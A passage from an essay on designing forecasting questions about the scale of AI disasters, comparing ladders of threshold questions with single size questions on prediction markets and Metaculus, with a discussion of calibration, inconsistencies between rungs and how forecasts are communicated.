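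There is some evidence that reading a whole ladder works better than relying on the nearest question, although it comes from ladders of deadlines rather than sizes. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, grouped 1,551 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 ladders. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, the price was 20% for a strike by that date, 63% for one by the end of March and 75% for one by the end of December. Someone who saw only one of these contracts could have concluded that a strike was unlikely or very likely, depending on which one they saw.

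Fan and colleagues then estimated the chance of each event within seven days, first from the price of the first contract with a deadline at least seven days away, and then by interpolating from the whole ladder. The ladder's Brier score was 0.033, against 0.062 for the single contract. When the ladder gave at least 50%, the event followed within a week 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the single contract. The ladder also gave fewer warnings, and warned of only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract. The single contract's price was too high an estimate of the seven-day chance because its deadline was often later than that, much as the probability of at least 50 casualties is too high an estimate of the probability of at least 200.

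### Ladders that contradict themselves

Manifold's series on AI death tolls gives 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000. The standard way to correct such a series is isotonic regression, which Fan and colleagues use. It replaces neighbouring forecasts that are in the wrong order with their average, here 55.5% for both. This removes the contradiction but implies, implausibly, that an AI disaster has no chance of killing between 1,000 and 10,000 people. A one-point error in the order can be a sign that the prices contain very little information about how many people a disaster would kill.

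Arbitrage removes most such errors on a busy market. Fan and colleagues found that contracts with later deadlines were more than two cents cheaper than those with earlier deadlines on only 0.6% of the days they checked. In the Manifold series, a trader could have bought Yes at 1,000 deaths for 55 and No at 10,000 for 44, paying 99 for a guaranteed return of at least 100. But few people would make that trade for a 1% profit in play money.

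Metaculus has no trading to correct forecasts that rate a larger disaster as more likely than a smaller one. It can put related questions on one page as a question group, which makes contradictions easier for a forecaster to spot. But it scores each question separately, doesn't require anyone to answer them all, and doesn't adjust the combined forecasts to make them consistent. Suppose two people give 10% and 20% for more than 50 casualties, and a third person, who is far more worried, answers only the 500-casualty question and gives 30%. The page would show roughly 15% for the smaller disaster and 30% for the larger one, although none of the three has contradicted themselves.

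The highest rungs are likely to be the least reliable. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) puts the gap between buying and selling prices on Kalshi at about two cents for contracts near 50 cents and five cents for those near the extremes. A five-cent gap is larger than the four-cent price implied by the 4% forecast on the top rungs of the example ladder. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compared three contracts on whether Bitcoin would pass a given price with the odds implied by the options market. The contracts were overpriced by about six percentage points on average, and the gap was largest for unlikely outcomes and distant dates. Three contracts on one asset are weak evidence, but the top rungs of an AI ladder also cover unlikely outcomes and distant dates. If they are overpriced too, the ladder will overstate the probability that forecasters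 give to extreme outcomes.

A ladder also spreads a limited number of forecasters across more questions. Metaculus tries to approve only as many questions as its community can give proper attention to, so nine questions about AI disasters leave room for fewer others. Distant deadlines make the shortage worse. The Manifold question about AI safety activists, which runs until 2040, has two traders. There is also little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an older forum post, found only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts from five years before resolution that could be scored.

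### Asking for the size instead

If a question asks how large the largest event will be, each forecaster draws one probability curve. Their forecasts for different thresholds can't contradict each other, because the probability of exceeding a threshold can only fall as the threshold rises. Metaculus already offers this for numerical questions, and readers can pick any value and see the probability that the answer will be below it. Small errors in the final damage estimate also matter less, because a revision like the one for the CDK attack would barely change anyone's score.

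*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) finds no compelling theoretical reason to ask for single numbers instead of whole distributions, since a decision maker can always extract the numbers afterwards. In practice, people may find some ways of describing a distribution easier than others. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared asking for the probability at a fixed value with asking for the value at a fixed probability. A ladder of thresholds uses the first method, with questions like "What is the chance of more than $1 billion in damage?" The second method would ask "What amount of damage has a 10% chance of being exceeded?" The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better, including on accuracy and on keeping answers in order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

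A ladder of thresholds can produce a good distribution under the right conditions. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) found that sets of Kalshi contracts gave well-calibrated forecasts of the whole range of outcomes for important economic variables. The ladder doesn't need many rungs, since the consumer price contracts in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) divided the possible outcomes into about five ranges on average. But those markets have many traders and settle on an official statistic within weeks or months, and AI disaster questions lack both advantages.

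The closest example for AI is Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question about the size of the worst AI disaster before 2027. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the original in a set meant to get people with confident but vague opinions about AI to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Three traders on Manifold gave a 64% chance to the lowest range, below 100 deaths or $100 million, and 5% to the highest, above 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Yet the page showed an expected size of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion.

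Almost all of that average comes from the top range, which has no upper limit. If each of the lower ranges counts at its midpoint, together they contribute only about 3. To reach 142, the top range must count as roughly

(142 − 3) ÷ 0.05 = 2,780

or nearly 2.8 million deaths. Angelini deals with open-ended ranges more cautiously, by assuming a midpoint based on the width of the neighbouring range. That would put the top range at 145 and cut the average to about 10, with exactly the same forecasts. A reader should therefore take probabilities from a forecast like this and ignore the average.

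The Manifold question also puts deaths and dollars on one scale, with 1,000 deaths equal to $1 billion. A reader can see that the chance of more than $1 billion or 1,000 deaths is about 15%, but can't get the chance of passing SB 53's 50 casualties, because that figure falls inside the lowest range. An author who wanted both of the law's thresholds would need two size questions, one for people and one for dollars.

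Choosing a scale for questions that ask for a dollar amount of damage is awkward. On an ordinary scale from zero to $1 trillion, $1 billion is a thousandth of the way along, so forecasters could barely mark it. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the damage by ten, leaves enough room around $1 billion but has no zero, so the question writer has to treat "no incident" as a result below the scale. To resolve the question, someone must also estimate the damage, even if everyone agrees that it was far above $1 billion.

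### When only one question will be read

The model question alone may be the best design for the many readers who will see a single number in a headline or a briefing. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, reviewed five cases of their use and recommended asking as little mental effort of users as possible, even reducing a forecast to one number where that is appropriate. The probability of a bad event is often a good number to choose, and it suits someone who wants to keep a particular risk low. Someone who weighs the consequences of every outcome, such as an official deciding how large a stockpile to buy, needs the distribution.

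Raftery's advice is about what to show people, so with enough forecasters, an author could still collect forecasts for a whole ladder and publish only the one at the legal figure. If only a dozen people are likely to take part, their time is probably better spent thinking hard about one question than answering nine. The author can start with the model question and add the other rungs later if it attracts enough forecasters, since adding them doesn't change the original question or interrupt its series.
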